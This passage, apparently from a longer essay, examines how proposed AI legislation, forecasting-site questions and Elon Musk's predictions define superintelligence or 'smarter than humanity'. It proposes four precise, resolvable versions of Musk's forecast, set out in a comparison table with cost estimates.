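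Because of this change, an AI that only equals people counts under the summary but not under the press release. Neither version specifies which people, how they work together, how long they have or how far ahead the AI must be. The ban might already cover systems on sale if "human" means a typical adult, but it might cover nothing for years if "human" means ideally coordinated humanity.

The second part of the definition is closer to what worries the sponsors, and it names an opponent. But it depends on that opponent's defences. A system that could overthrow a government with weak computer security might be unable to do so after the government fixed the problem. Developers would need to know how secure the government was to know whether their product was legal.

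An earlier U.S. Senate bill, Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make developers submit advanced AI systems to a testing program in the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day. The program would also help Congress determine whether AI systems might reach superintelligence. Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills, gives the threshold for an advanced system as more than 10²⁶ operations in training and describes superintelligence partly in terms of "superhuman cognitive performance". That phrase is as vague as Sanders and Casar's wording, but an official can count operations without knowing what "superhuman" means, so testing could begin before anyone had settled the definition.

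### What forecasting questions ask

Forecasting sites eventually have to decide whether an event has happened, so their questions need precise criteria. One Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, by casens, is about the gap between a weak form of general AI and the first superintelligence. By November 2024, 283 people had answered it. Their median was 42 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 12 to 142 months. But the headline and median alone don't show whether the AI has to outperform one person or everyone.

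Another Metaculus question, about general AI, lists specific tasks. In the copy on Longterm Wiki, a single system must meet several criteria, "all completable by at least some humans", such as passing a two-hour test in which judges try to tell it from a person. This resembles the separate-efforts rule for search tasks, because a different person could meet each criterion. However, the criteria only require the system to match people, not to outperform them all.

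A question on the prediction market Manifold, *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*, is about whether a single superintelligence will become more powerful than any single government, a group that is easier to picture than all of humanity. But its creator decides the result by personal judgement and asks readers to help define "superintelligence" more rigorously.

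Musk's forecasts came without any such rules. In March 2024, he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of predictions, marks the first part as wrong because no AI in 2025 surpassed any single human "across the full range of cognitive tasks". That may be a fair reading, but Musk hadn't mentioned a full range of tasks, so the archive had to add that condition to reach a verdict.

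### Musk's forecast as three questions

Musk now predicts that AI will become smarter than humanity collectively in 2030 or 2031. The first three columns of this table restate his forecast as questions that someone could settle, one for each reading. The fourth replaces humanity with a named group. In all four columns, the AI side is whatever a single company can run without human help, and the deadline is the end of 2031.

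| | Separate efforts | Actual organization | Ideal coordination | Named group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Everyone alive, estimated from a random sample of 10,000 | All firms, universities and governments | Everyone alive | 1,000 specialists |
| Coordination | None, with outputs added up | As it was in 2025 | The best possible for people with normal reading speed and memory | A shared goal and managers of their choice |
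| Time | One day | One year | One year | Three months |
| Tools | Computers without AI | Those they used in 2025 | Anything released before 2026 | Anything released before 2026 |
| Tasks | Translating, transcribing, proofreading and labelling photographs | Fifty one-year tasks that each occupied at least 1,000 people in 2025 | The same fifty | Twenty shorter tasks from the same fields |
| Margin | Twice the output on all four | Twice the output, half the time or half the errors on 45 | The same, on 45 | The same, on 18 |

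The separate-efforts reading is the easiest to satisfy by spending money, because a company could run more copies of its AI without the AI learning to do anything new. If everyone alive could transcribe 415 billion entries in a day, the AI would have to transcribe twice that, or 830 billion. That would take about 2.1 million copies transcribing 400,000 entries each. If each copy cost $10 an hour, roughly what Sumner paid when he rewrote Bun, the day would cost about $500 million.

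Under the actual organization reading, an arbiter would compare the AI's results with the record for 2025. The minimum of 1,000 people per task excludes neglected problems, and the fixed year keeps the benchmark from changing. But the arbiter would have to find comparable records for all fifty tasks, and firms keep many of their results secret.

The question about ideal coordination would need judges. It could resolve as yes if, say, 12 out of 15 agreed that no arrangement of people would have kept the AI from winning by the required margin, but this would measure the judges' beliefs about arrangements nobody had observed. A negative answer could rest on actual results, because if real teams working under the same conditions kept the AI below the margin on six of the fifty tasks, ideally coordinated people could have done so too.

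The two questions about the same fifty tasks also let us check whether a forecaster is consistent. Ideally coordinated people could copy the organizations of 2025, so anyone who gives the AI a 40% chance of beating actual organization should give it no more than a 40% chance of beating ideal coordination. "Smarter than all of humanity" doesn't allow this check, because a forecaster can switch between readings without noticing.

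Only the named group, 1,000 specialists working for three months, could take part in an actual contest. At $100 an hour and about 500 working hours each, they would cost about $50 million. The smallest group that fits Google DeepMind's minimum standard, 20,000 experts working for ten years, would cost about $40 billion at the same rate. In Ngo's notation, an AI that beat the specialists would be roughly a (three months, 1,000)-AGI, although the notation doesn't specify how people organize themselves.

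However, a thousand specialists are only a small part of humanity. They might not include the one person who could solve a problem, and three months is too short for many of the projects that make large organizations impressive. An AI that beat them would therefore fall well short of what Musk predicted. But the organizers could hold the contest every year. To find out how much coordination helps, they could also divide the specialists into teams that work in different ways.
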